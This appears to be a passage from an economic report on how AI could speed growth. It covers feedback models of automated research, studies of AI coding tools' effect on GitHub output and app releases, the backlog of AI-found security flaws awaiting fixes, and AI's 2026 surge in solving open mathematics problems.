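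Automating research and automating ordinary work also reinforce each other. When AI does all research and the economy reinvests a constant share of output, growth becomes explosive if the returns to research (r) exceed labour's share of income. Labour's share is now about 60 percent, so an r of 1/3 is too low and an r of 3/5 is at the threshold. But if robots did enough ordinary work to push labour's share below a third, an r of 1/3 would suffice, so low returns to research don't rule out explosive growth on their own.

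Full automation could also happen without a breakthrough in robotics. If someone can build a machine that does a person's job at some fixed cost, and wages keep rising, the machine will eventually be cheaper than the worker, though we can't tell from this argument when that will happen. Trammell and Korinek looked at the supply chains for robots and computer equipment in 2025 and found little sign of machines driving growth by themselves.

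Researchers disagree about whether automating research or automating ordinary work will matter more. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for ordinary work. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of this, roughly a fifth, to research and development, and about half to investment in more capital. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so AI companies have a much larger market outside research.

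The figure of a fifth seems too low as a guide to the long run. Firms buy more equipment partly because new ideas make it worth buying, and without new ideas the gains from extra equipment would gradually run out. Research accounts for half of TFP growth alone, which was 0.8 percent a year. But Erdil and Barnett's points about revenue and about researchers' daily work don't depend on this. They list 14 tasks of medical scientists, from preparing tissue samples to writing grant applications, and judge that abstract reasoning is enough for only six, including one of the five most important.

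They conclude that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. In 2026, AI solved famous open problems in mathematics while most office workers still had their jobs, which fits this prediction badly. But mathematics needs no physical materials such as tissue samples, so it may be the field where the prediction was most likely to fail. The order they predict remains plausible for medicine or materials science.

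### One economist, two very different estimates

Anton Korinek is an author of both the feedback model, which can produce a singularity within six years, and the Anthropic Institute scenarios, in which research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. He worked on the feedback model while at the University of Virginia and now leads the institute's work on the economics of transformative AI. The two results are compatible because they concern different questions.

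In the scenarios, research spending is the same share of GDP with or without AI, so it grows as AI raises GDP. By 2030, research spending in the extreme scenario is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, which lifts the yearly growth of the stock of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent. Since most of the increase in spending comes late in the period, the stock is only 0.6 percent higher by 2030. Even if research spending stayed 32 percent higher permanently, the long-run gain would be about 10 percent and would take decades to arrive.

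| | Feedback model, six-year simulation | Anthropic Institute scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| How AI adds to research | AI does research tasks itself | AI raises GDP, which enlarges the research budget |
| How research affects AI | Better software and chips supply more AI labour | It doesn't; AI's progress is an input to the model |
| Returns to research | Different for software, hardware and other fields | 0.35 for the whole economy |
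| Elasticity between tasks | 1 | 0.5 |
| Research software that AI automates | All of it | Not modelled separately |

The first two rows matter most. If AI raised research effort tenfold in mid-2026 and kept it there, with the rest of the scenarios' equation for ideas unchanged, the stock of ideas would be about 36 percent higher by the start of 2030 instead of 0.6 percent. This calculation uses the same low returns to research as the scenarios, so the official figure is small mainly because of the assumption that AI enlarges research by a third at most. Low returns would matter more later, after the initial burst of growth in ideas had faded.

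The second row means that the scenarios can't show AI improving itself, whatever numbers a user enters. Any gains from self-improvement can enter only through the assumptions about how much AI can do and how much time it saves. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe their estimate of the research effect as probably a lower bound.

In the extreme scenario, AI automates 27 percent of all labour tasks by 2030, about twice the other model's 13 percent threshold for explosive growth, yet almost none of that year's 15 percent growth comes from research. An economy could therefore cross the threshold well before growth became explosive, and a year of very fast growth could come from automating existing work without any feedback loop.

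### What could slow the loops

A thousand AI chemists sharing one laboratory would have to wait to run their experiments. AI research has a similar limit, because researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Epoch AI's article puts the chance of an explosion in software alone at about even if only researchers' effort matters, but lower if experiments matter too. It cites the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, 0.7, as a rough guide to how well effort can replace experiments. If effort and experiments each made up half the cost of research, that elasticity would cap the gain from adding AI researchers at about fivefold.

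Supporters of the first route reply that AI can get more from each experiment, since a single large system can consider combinations of ideas that no human team could, and need not divide a problem among people who take weeks to exchange results. Trammell and Korinek consider this possible but can offer little evidence. Supporters also argue that laboratories and data centres grow with output, so a larger economy can run more experiments, and the economic loop continues even if the software loop stalls. But the economic loop could then go only as fast as new facilities are built, and six years would be ambitious. Some experiments also have to happen in sequence, and more laboratories wouldn't shorten a ten-year study of ageing.

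Lack of profit could also be an obstacle. A company that spends a billion dollars developing a better battery expects to sell it for years before a rival improves on it. If AI let rivals release a better one within a month, the company might never recover its costs and would invest less. In some of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, this drop in investment keeps automated research from raising growth at all. The objection is weaker where governments pay for research, or where a company keeps improving its own product and uses the results itself, as AI developers do.

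Energy and raw materials limit growth by both routes, but perhaps not soon. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface over the same period. If land and other fixed resources keep a 5 percent share of income and machines do everything else, growth in Trammell and Korinek's formula settles at the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) divided by 0.05. Even 1 percent TFP growth would then support output growth of 20 percent a year.

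That reply depends on the assumption that an economy can work around scarce resources fairly easily. Over short periods it usually can't, because existing factories need the amount of power they were built to use. If output grew by 20 percent a year and energy use kept pace, within about 47 years people would need as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Scarce resources would therefore probably interrupt an acceleration and eventually end it, but they are a poor reason to expect none.

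Regulation seems the more immediate obstacle, especially for machines that work among people. Robots in hospitals and homes could raise the kind of safety fears that led California to ban Waymo's cars from its freeways. Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of job losses before growth takes off, which would give voters a motive and the time to demand restrictions. Trammell and Korinek doubt that governments could permanently steer technology towards work that keeps labour's share high, because the lost output would be so large. Even without a permanent ban, though, fifteen years of licences, trials and lawsuits would be enough to prevent a transformation by 2040. Unless governments regulate it directly, the software loop is less exposed to such delays, because an AI company needs few outside permits to use one model to improve the next.

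Some work may remain human because customers want it to. Parents may prefer a person to look after their children, and fans watch athletes because they are human. Trammell and Korinek compare such work to horses and sailboats. People still spend money on both, but neither holds back transport, because cars and motorboats meet most needs. Human care would limit growth only if people refused to accept much more of everything else in its place.

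So far, new kinds of work have appeared whenever machines took over old ones. Lists of today's tasks leave out this future work, so Trammell and Korinek accept that full automation is further off than the lists suggest. But they doubt this pattern can continue forever, because people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and a machine with all of them could do the new tasks too.

Robots might be able to build other robots but do little for consumers, a case that fits neither camp neatly. Trammell and Korinek show that the stock of machines could then grow explosively while people's consumption still depended on slow improvements in human work. Factories, power plants and data centres would multiply, but someone who needed a night nurse would wait as long as before.

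## Software: how much extra code becomes software that people use

Software is the best place to measure how much human steps limit the gains from faster machines, because developers leave a dated, public record of most of their work. Much of this record is on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together.

Suppose a volunteer adds a shopping list to a free recipe app. She writes lines of code in several files and saves each set of related changes, with a short description, as a commit. When the shopping list works, she opens a pull request to ask the app's other developers to check her changes and merge them into the main version. All the app's code is in one repository, which is roughly a project. Every few weeks the team packages the code as a numbered release, and people who install it may never use the shopping list.

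### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests code as a person types. Interactive agents such as Claude Code, which arrived in early 2025, edit several files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which arrived in May 2025, take an assignment, work alone and submit a finished pull request. The researchers identified users of some tools from traces in public code, such as a settings file named after Claude, and users of others from confidential Microsoft records.

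People often try a new tool during a busy spell, which can make any tool look productive. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who was active at the same time of year, one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits in the weeks before. Going back a year also kept undetected AI users out of the comparison group. The table shows how much more the adopters produced than their matches 21 to 30 weeks after they started using a tool. For autonomous agents, it counts the work the agents submitted.

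| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 |

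The last column adds the separate effects to a starting level of 1, which gives 1 + 2.28 + 7.41 + 6.58 ≈ 17.3 for lines of code. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so Demirer and colleagues didn't observe a single group of developers whose output rose seventeenfold. The 1.3 for releases covers only the other two kinds of tool, because autonomous agents can't publish a release.

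The multiples also give every developer equal weight, and the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among developers who had averaged 0.4 a week, but by 62 percent among those who had averaged about 21. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 percent, but their combined output rises by only 11 percent. Total output therefore rises by less than the table suggests. Still, merged pull requests and new repositories across GitHub have both climbed above their earlier trends since early 2025, pull requests by more.

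Lines of code exaggerate the change further, because agents tend to write longer code for the same job. Longer code doesn't add commits or releases, so it is fairer to compare commits (2.8 times as many) with releases (1.3 times as many).

Better models seem to explain why the effect on commits grew over time. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the effect jumped after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Among the 2022 autocomplete users, whose model stayed the same, the effect showed no such rise as they gained practice.

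### The same test on tools without AI

To see whether busy spells could explain the results, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two tools that contain no AI, GitHub Pro, which is a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Adopting either tool came with a burst of activity that mostly faded within weeks. After about half a year, commits were up 23 percent among Docker users, compared with 109 percent among users of interactive agents. Docker may be useful in its own right, so Demirer and colleagues treat its effect as the most that busy spells could explain, which is much less than the agents' effect on commits.

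The results for the first and last stages, lines of code and releases, are less reassuring. Users of both tools produced about 180 percent more lines of code, not far below the 228 percent for autocomplete users. Docker users' releases rose by 12 percent, which is slightly more than the rise for autocomplete users and over half the rise for users of interactive agents. AI's true effect on releases may therefore be smaller than 30 percent.

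Experiments avoid the problem of busy spells, but their results are mixed. Demirer and colleagues cite field trials in which autocomplete raised developers' productivity by about 26 percent, and a randomised trial in early 2025 in which agents made experienced developers 19 percent less productive. The newest models in their own data date from the end of 2025, so none of these figures applies to the agents of late 2026.

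### How the elasticity of 0.25 comes out, and how firm it is

To turn the fading gains into an elasticity, Demirer and colleagues apply the formula from the earlier code-and-review example at each stage, with a weight θ in place of equal shares:

gain at this stage = (θ × (gain at the previous stage)^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Gains are multiples, so a 51 percent rise is 1.51. The weight θ is how much a stage depends on material from the previous one, and σ is again the elasticity. A low θ makes gains fade quickly across all stages, while a low σ concentrates the loss at the first human stage.

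They fit the formula to autocomplete alone because it helps only with writing code, whereas agents also help at later stages. The best fit is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and 3.28^−3 is 0.028. The formula then gives 0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25 = 0.271. Since 0.271^(−1/3) = 1.54, it predicts 54 percent more files, close to the measured 51 percent. Applying the formula four more times, each time to the previous result, gives 9 percent more releases, compared with a measured 10 percent.

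If code became free and unlimited, the 0.028 would drop to zero. Files would rise by 59 percent and, after four more rounds, releases would rise by 9.5 percent instead of 9.1. By these numbers, releases had already gained nearly as much from the autocomplete of 2022 as they could from cheaper code alone. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, the limit depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. With the same θ, files could rise by at most 31 percent if σ were 0.5 and 125 percent if it were 0.75.

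Releases by users of interactive agents have already risen by 20 percent, which exceeds the 9.5 percent limit. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the help that agents give at later stages, such as summarising changes for a reviewer. The limit applies only to AI that does nothing but write code.

Another explanation is that the elasticity σ is higher than 0.25. The low estimate depends largely on the steep drop from lines of code to files, and lines of code are the least trustworthy measure in the data. If we start from files instead, σ = 1 with θ = 0.65 fits the later stages about as well as σ = 0.25 for autocomplete, and much better for interactive agents.

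| Stage | Autocomplete: measured | σ = 0.25, from lines | σ = 1, from files | Interactive agents: measured | σ = 0.25, from lines | σ = 1, from files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | starting point | +187% | +58% | starting point |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +31% | +109% | +32% | +98% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +19% | +65% | +20% | +56% |
| Repositories | +14% | +13% | +12% | +26% | +13% | +34% |
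| Releases | +10% | +9% | +8% | +20% | +9% | +21% |

The good fit for agents doesn't prove that the elasticity is one, because agents also help with commits and pull requests, which would produce similar numbers even if the elasticity were lower. But if agents multiplied the number of files by ten and helped with nothing else, releases would rise by about 51 percent with an elasticity of one, and by no more than 14 percent with an elasticity of 0.25.

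Both calculations hold human effort at the later stages fixed. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, Demirer recommends that companies reassign people from writing code to merging, releasing and maintaining it. If companies do this, releases could rise without any improvement in AI. The study would capture only the changes that developers made in their first 30 weeks.

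### More new apps, little extra use

A release does not yet benefit anyone, so Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play declined for a long time, reaching 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. Growth did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs whose developers seem to use AI less.

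For every store except SourceForge, they also added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google and kept declining for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

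The extra apps may be poor, because AI has made it easier to publish untested, unpolished apps. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but hard to find, since search results and recommendations show only a limited number. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

Later figures weaken the idea that users only needed more time to find the new apps. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that the App Store gained almost 560,000 apps in the first half of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is on pace to add 1 million new apps* (2026). That is nearly as many as in all of 2025 and twice as many as in the first half of 2025, while total downloads grew by only 2 percent, according to Mendes's *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (2026). By the end of June 2026, apps released in 2025 had had at least six months to find an audience. The number of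 new apps also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, since it peaked at 890,000 in 2016 and had fallen by more than half by 2022.

Users can benefit from new apps even if downloads stay flat. Someone who replaces a clumsy budgeting app with a better one benefits without spending more time budgeting. Demirer and colleagues reject this possibility because the share of new apps that reach even a small audience has fallen, but the number of such apps can rise while their share falls. If the number of new Apple apps doubles and the share with at least ten ratings drops from 21 to 14 percent, a third more apps reach that mark. Some of those could suit a few hundred people very well. Similarly, research that Demirer and colleagues cite finds that language models tripled new book releases on Amazon and lowered their average quality, but the extra titles still gave readers some benefit.

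Failed apps that took little effort may also be worthwhile for the people who make them. Digital Trends' *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* describes a Chicago engineer who had never made an app before. The engineer's first app took seven weeks and drew 1,300 downloads, while the second took about a week and drew 20,000. Total downloads can stay flat despite such successes if most of the new users would otherwise have downloaded something else.

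The largest gap in the evidence is software that companies write for themselves. If a hospital uses AI to build a better nurse rota system, it adds nothing to an app store and probably nothing to public GitHub, so the only sign would be that the hospital runs more smoothly. Demirer and colleagues could identify only about a quarter of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agents, because the rest worked entirely in private repositories. Business software could well matter more to national output than another free phone app, and businesses may find it easier to get their own staff to use what they build.

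### Security flaws: recorded, fixed and exploited

When someone finds a security flaw in a program, they tell its maintainers, the people who look after the code. The maintainers check the report and write a fix, but attackers may try to exploit the flaw first. Each flaw recorded in CVE, a public catalogue, has its own number.

The CVE catalogue has grown very fast. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total reached 100,000 in November. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 new entries in the first eight months of 2026, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the total at 93,450 by November 9. If the two counts are comparable, the pace more than doubled, from about 240 new entries a day through August to about 510 a day between then and November 9. Some of the growth since earlier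 years is administrative, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

Known attacks have risen much less. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, found that recorded flaws rose by 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while flaws known to be exploited rose by 10 percent, according to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI. That is 1.3 percent, about the same as for flaws in general, so the ones AI finds don't seem unusually trivial. Across all flaws, the number exploited within a month of publication held steady at about 200.

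Exploitation isn't the final output of this chain in the way that use is for app development, because defenders want no exploitation at all. Even before AI, attackers used only a small fraction of known flaws, so a longer list doesn't necessarily help them. Some of the new flaws also entered the catalogue together with a fix. Exploitation can come months or years after publication, so part of the gap may close.

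Fixes are the better equivalent of a software release, and the clearest record comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. By May, Anthropic was already describing fixes as harder to come by than flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). The company's public figures for open-source software, meaning programs whose code anyone can read, stood as follows on November 2:

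| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers have published a fix | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger | 217 |

VulnCheck divides the bottom row by the top one to get a fix rate of 0.6 percent. It adds that Anthropic recorded nearly 12,000 more findings between September and November but only 15 more fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that the count of 217 leaves out fixes by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. Dividing the 629 published fixes by the 5,087 reported flaws gives 12 percent, which is more useful because maintainers can hardly fix a flaw they haven't heard about. That rate is still low, but many maintainers had probably had little time to respond, because the ledger more than doubled in size between September and November.

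Most of the findings are held up before any maintainer sees them. By October, Anthropic had found about 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000, and it blamed a shortage of reviewers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The company then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, leaving the checking to people who are often volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of the reports they received from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't security flaws and the other 6 were minor.

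Organisations with paid staff who can change their own code have done much better. With Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. At that point, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. METR finds that Microsoft, which lists flaws when it fixes them, was on course to list about 2.5 times as many in 2026 as in 2025. Only 1.3 percent of Microsoft's entries credit AI, so we don't know how much of the rise AI caused. But the figures suggest that fixing flaws can be a severe bottleneck for volunteers and a manageable one for a company that can assign more engineers to it.

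Anthropic's public figures also leave out most of what its partners found. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. Outsiders can't tell how many of those flaws the partners fixed.

Software flaws can still cause harm when systems go unpatched. In November, more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records system, entered the CVE catalogue. Baines reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (2026) that VulnCheck put vulnerable copies online as decoys, and attackers struck within about a day. Over the next three weeks they made more than 1,000 attacks using eight flaws, two of which dated from earlier in the year. None of the eight appeared on the US government's list of exploited flaws, so such lists may be growing slowly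 partly because they miss some attacks.

### From software to other sectors

The software evidence supports the weak-link view in general, but it doesn't settle the value of the elasticity. The match between the 0.25 from software and Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is weak evidence if an elasticity of one explains most of the same data. The two figures also measure different things, and extra code may make up for a shortage of reviewers much better or worse than extra software makes up for a shortage of nurses.

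People who expect rapid transformation can point out that AI has quickly taken on more of the steps in producing software. Autocomplete raised pull requests by 11 percent in 2022, and interactive agents raised them by 65 percent three years later. If AI also takes over checking and testing, the current gap between code and releases will be a poor guide to future gaps. But Anthropic's security reports progressed slowly, which shows that checking was still a serious obstacle in late 2026, even for a leading AI company.

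Even if the gains reached every developer, the direct effect on GDP would be modest. Software is such a small part of GDP that a 30 percent rise in its output would produce a one-time increase in GDP of only about 0.6 percent. Judging by the app stores, an extra release seems to be worth less than an average one, which would lower that figure. Better internal software could raise it by making other industries more productive.

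More of the gains from AI could reach the final product in sectors with fewer human steps. Based on Demirer and colleagues' numbers, unlimited output at one stage would raise the next stage's output by at most 59 percent, and output five stages later by less than 10 percent. A customer service worker's answer goes straight to the customer, so help in writing it improves the final product almost at once. A potential medicine has to pass tests in cells, animals and people, and each takes far longer than a code review.

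Demand also differs between sectors. Phone users already have more apps than they can try, so another 500,000 may add little. If AI could help hospitals perform more operations, patients on waiting lists would use the extra capacity immediately.

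## Which fields of discovery speed up most

A mathematician can do most of her work with a computer, while a biologist also needs cells, animals and eventually patients. AI can therefore take over more of the mathematician's job than of the biologist's. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones of the weak-link model), has worked out how much this difference could affect the speed of discovery.

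### How much of a field AI can do

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research in any field as a set of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some. How much AI speeds up the field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Jones measures these bottlenecks with a parameter θ, which plays the role of ρ in the earlier formulas. His main examples use θ = −1, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

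Suppose AI takes over some of the tasks that people do now, and machines become λ times as productive. With θ = −1 and an unchanged budget, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (m/√λ + h)².

Here h is the share of today's research budget that pays for the tasks people will keep, and m is the share that pays for machines today, scaled up by the increase in the number of tasks they do.

In two hypothetical fields, people account for two-thirds of research spending, roughly the actual share in the United States, and machines do half of the tasks. In the first field, AI takes over 90 percent of people's tasks, so h is 2/3 × 0.10 = 0.067. Machines' share of all tasks rises from 50 to 95 percent, so m is 1/3 × 95/50 = 0.633. In the second field, AI takes over 40 percent of people's tasks, and the same calculation gives h = 0.4 and m = 0.467. If machines also become ten times as productive,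 progress speeds up 14-fold in the first field and 3.3-fold in the second.

| Productivity of machines | Speed-up if AI takes over 90 percent of people's tasks | Speed-up if AI takes over 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 times higher | 14 | 3.3 |
| 100 times higher | 59 | 5.0 |
| Unlimited | 225 | 6.3 |
| Unlimited for AI, but half of today's equipment doesn't improve | 18 | 3.1 |

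If the rise in productivity is unlimited rather than a hundredfold, the speed-up almost quadruples in the first field but grows by only a quarter in the second. The bottom row shows the results if half of the spending on existing machines goes to things AI can't improve, such as telescopes, centrifuges and laboratory buildings. Equipment then becomes the main bottleneck in the first field, and the limit on its speed-up falls from 225 to 18.

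Benjamin Jones calls AI "transformative" for a field if it speeds up progress tenfold. At θ = −1, AI would have to take over at least about half of people's tasks to do this, however good it is at them. If it took over 60 percent, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80 percent about ten times. Much smaller speed-ups would still matter in the long run. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's level instead of 15 times.

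He and his co-authors have since estimated that if AI did all the non-physical work, progress would speed up by as much as 15 times in computer science and statistics, and three to four times in chemistry and biology. In the formula above, a limit of 15 corresponds to a field that spends about a quarter of its budget on work AI can't do, and a limit of three to four to one that spends half or slightly more.

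The least certain input is θ, which nobody has measured for AI. An earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a typical value of about −1. But that estimate comes from how people combine in research teams, and a brilliant AI may make up for a slow laboratory better or worse than a brilliant researcher makes up for a weak colleague. If θ were −0.5, the limits for the two invented fields would be 3,375 and 16 instead of 225 and 6.3. The first field would still gain more, but the size of the gap depends heavily on θ.

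### Mathematics in 2026

In the same paper, published in September 2025, Benjamin Jones wrote that a superintelligent AI could enormously speed up progress in pure mathematics and software design, because thinking makes up nearly all of the work in those fields. He expected only modest gains in drug development and particle physics, where the need for experiments would limit progress. His prediction for mathematics has held up well.

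For most of 2026, evidence of a speedup was thin. In August, METR checked whether people had begun to solve problems on well-known lists faster. Mathematicians had settled 13 of the 100 open problems on one list, by the mathematician Ben Green, from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Across five such lists, METR found only three problems, or parts of problems, that AI had helped to solve in 2026. It considered an acceleration likely but described this evidence as weak.

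The autumn results made those counts out of date. In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI's 372 results followed on October 6. On November 20 Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge, helped by the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

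djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, compares this wave with the past by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI solved 32 in the six months to early December. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, while 32 in six months is a pace of 64 a year, or about 70 times the old average.

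A rise of that size can't last, even if AI keeps improving, because the list is fixed. Mathematicians had already solved some of the 100 problems before this wave, so fewer than 68 remain, and at 64 a year they would run out in about a year. If the hardest ones take longer, the pace will drop sooner. Extending the series would require new problems comparable to the old ones.

A ranking by mentions draws on what mathematicians wrote in the ordinary course of their work, but it probably favours old problems with memorable names, in fields that publish a lot. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. OpenAI's October release included 90 of those 500 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic carry the most weight in this ranking, which creates a potential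 conflict of interest because the same companies' models are solving the problems. Epoch AI avoids this by having mathematicians sort FrontierMath's open problems by significance (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Still, the rankings by mentions and by importance both show that AI has solved many prominent problems, so the surge isn't limited to easy ones.

Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was also about a fifth. These figures are evidence against another suspicion, that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A counterexample refutes a general claim with a single case, so a computer can search for one by trying many possibilities, whereas a general proof has to cover every case.

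Leech and colleagues report that 63 percent of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 234 of roughly 4,000 problems, or 6 percent. OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't compare success rates between fields such as geometry and probability.

Low success rates matter less when attempts are cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for a typical result costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, 17 attempts per full solution would cost $1,700 to $17,000, at most a few months of a mathematician's salary. A person would hardly have time to work on 17 famous problems in order to solve one.

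Mathematicians' own productivity seems to have risen much less. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates a personal gain of about 50 percent, although AI now does in minutes some steps that used to take hours. A gain of that size implies that those steps were only about a third of the original work, if they now take no time. The rest includes thinking of theorems worth proving, reorganising the argument and understanding the result.

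The two measures can differ so much because they count different things. Most of the problems in OpenAI's release needed only a single prompt, without a mathematician working alongside the model. A mathematician who wants to understand every result she publishes can publish only as fast as she learns. Even so, dynomight expects people who stay involved in the work to get much faster, because today's mathematicians are mostly automating parts of an old way of working.

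### Why some fields move first

Mathematicians can check an answer with little effort. Many of the new proofs come with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could check by reading, but a computer checked it in hours. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* (Singal, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library of proofs declared full confidence in the proof one day after its release.

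Easy checking also helps companies train the models. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. Five years earlier, an OpenAI model scored 55 percent on a test of school arithmetic, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60 percent. A model can attempt millions of such problems during training and find out each time whether it succeeded, which it couldn't do when learning to design ten-year clinical trials.

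Mathematics also benefits from inputs that are already digital, since a model can read the earlier literature and needs no samples or instruments. Getting from an idea to a result requires no physical steps either, so a thousand attempts can run at once and finish the same afternoon.

Some fields with all three features had not sped up by August, though. To measure progress in Stockfish, a free chess program, a tester has each new version play 20,000 games against the same older opponent. METR found that Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. Gurobi, a commercial program that companies use for problems such as scheduling, became 13, 9, 13 and 0.6 percent faster in its four releases from 2022 to 2025, though the next annual release could still show a jump.

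METR is puzzled by the lack of acceleration in such optimisation work and suggests several explanations. AI may be worse at these problems than at proofs. Companies may keep their improvements secret, or people may have spent less on these problems than on, say, the search for security flaws. If money is the main reason, we should expect acceleration to depend on fashion and funding as well as the nature of the field, and a slow field could speed up suddenly once someone decides to invest in it.

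This happened with matrix multiplication, which means multiplying two tables of numbers and takes up much of the world's computing. Mathematicians use an exponent to describe how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the tables, so a lower exponent means less work for very large tables. Six improvements after 2010 lowered the best known exponent by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.371, and in August METR saw no acceleration. In October OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined. A month later the company released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

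A flat series is therefore weak evidence that AI can't help a field, especially one where people can check results on a computer. The three features explain why a field can speed up quickly, but they don't determine when it will.

### Twice as many papers

Problem lists exist for few fields outside mathematics, but nearly all scientists publish papers. Many first post them on arXiv, a website for research that journals have not yet reviewed. In January 2026, researchers posted 377 papers there in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, close to the 2025 average of 368 a month. By July, the monthly count had reached 743. Growth differed widely between areas of mathematics, and METR warns against treating these counts as a measure of discoveries.

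The number of results depends on how many papers there are and how many results each contains. James Brand's study of arXiv found few signs that papers had begun to contain more results, but its data mostly ran only to 2025. The doubling in combinatorics came later. The study is therefore good evidence about the effect of earlier models, but little evidence about the effect of models from late 2026.

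Twice as many papers may not mean twice as many results, because the extra papers may contain less than the earlier ones. Many researchers didn't bother to write up small results when it took weeks, but now it may take only a day. If the extra papers contain half as much as the earlier ones, doubling the number of papers means 50 percent more results, and if they only divide the same work into smaller pieces, the number of results doesn't increase.

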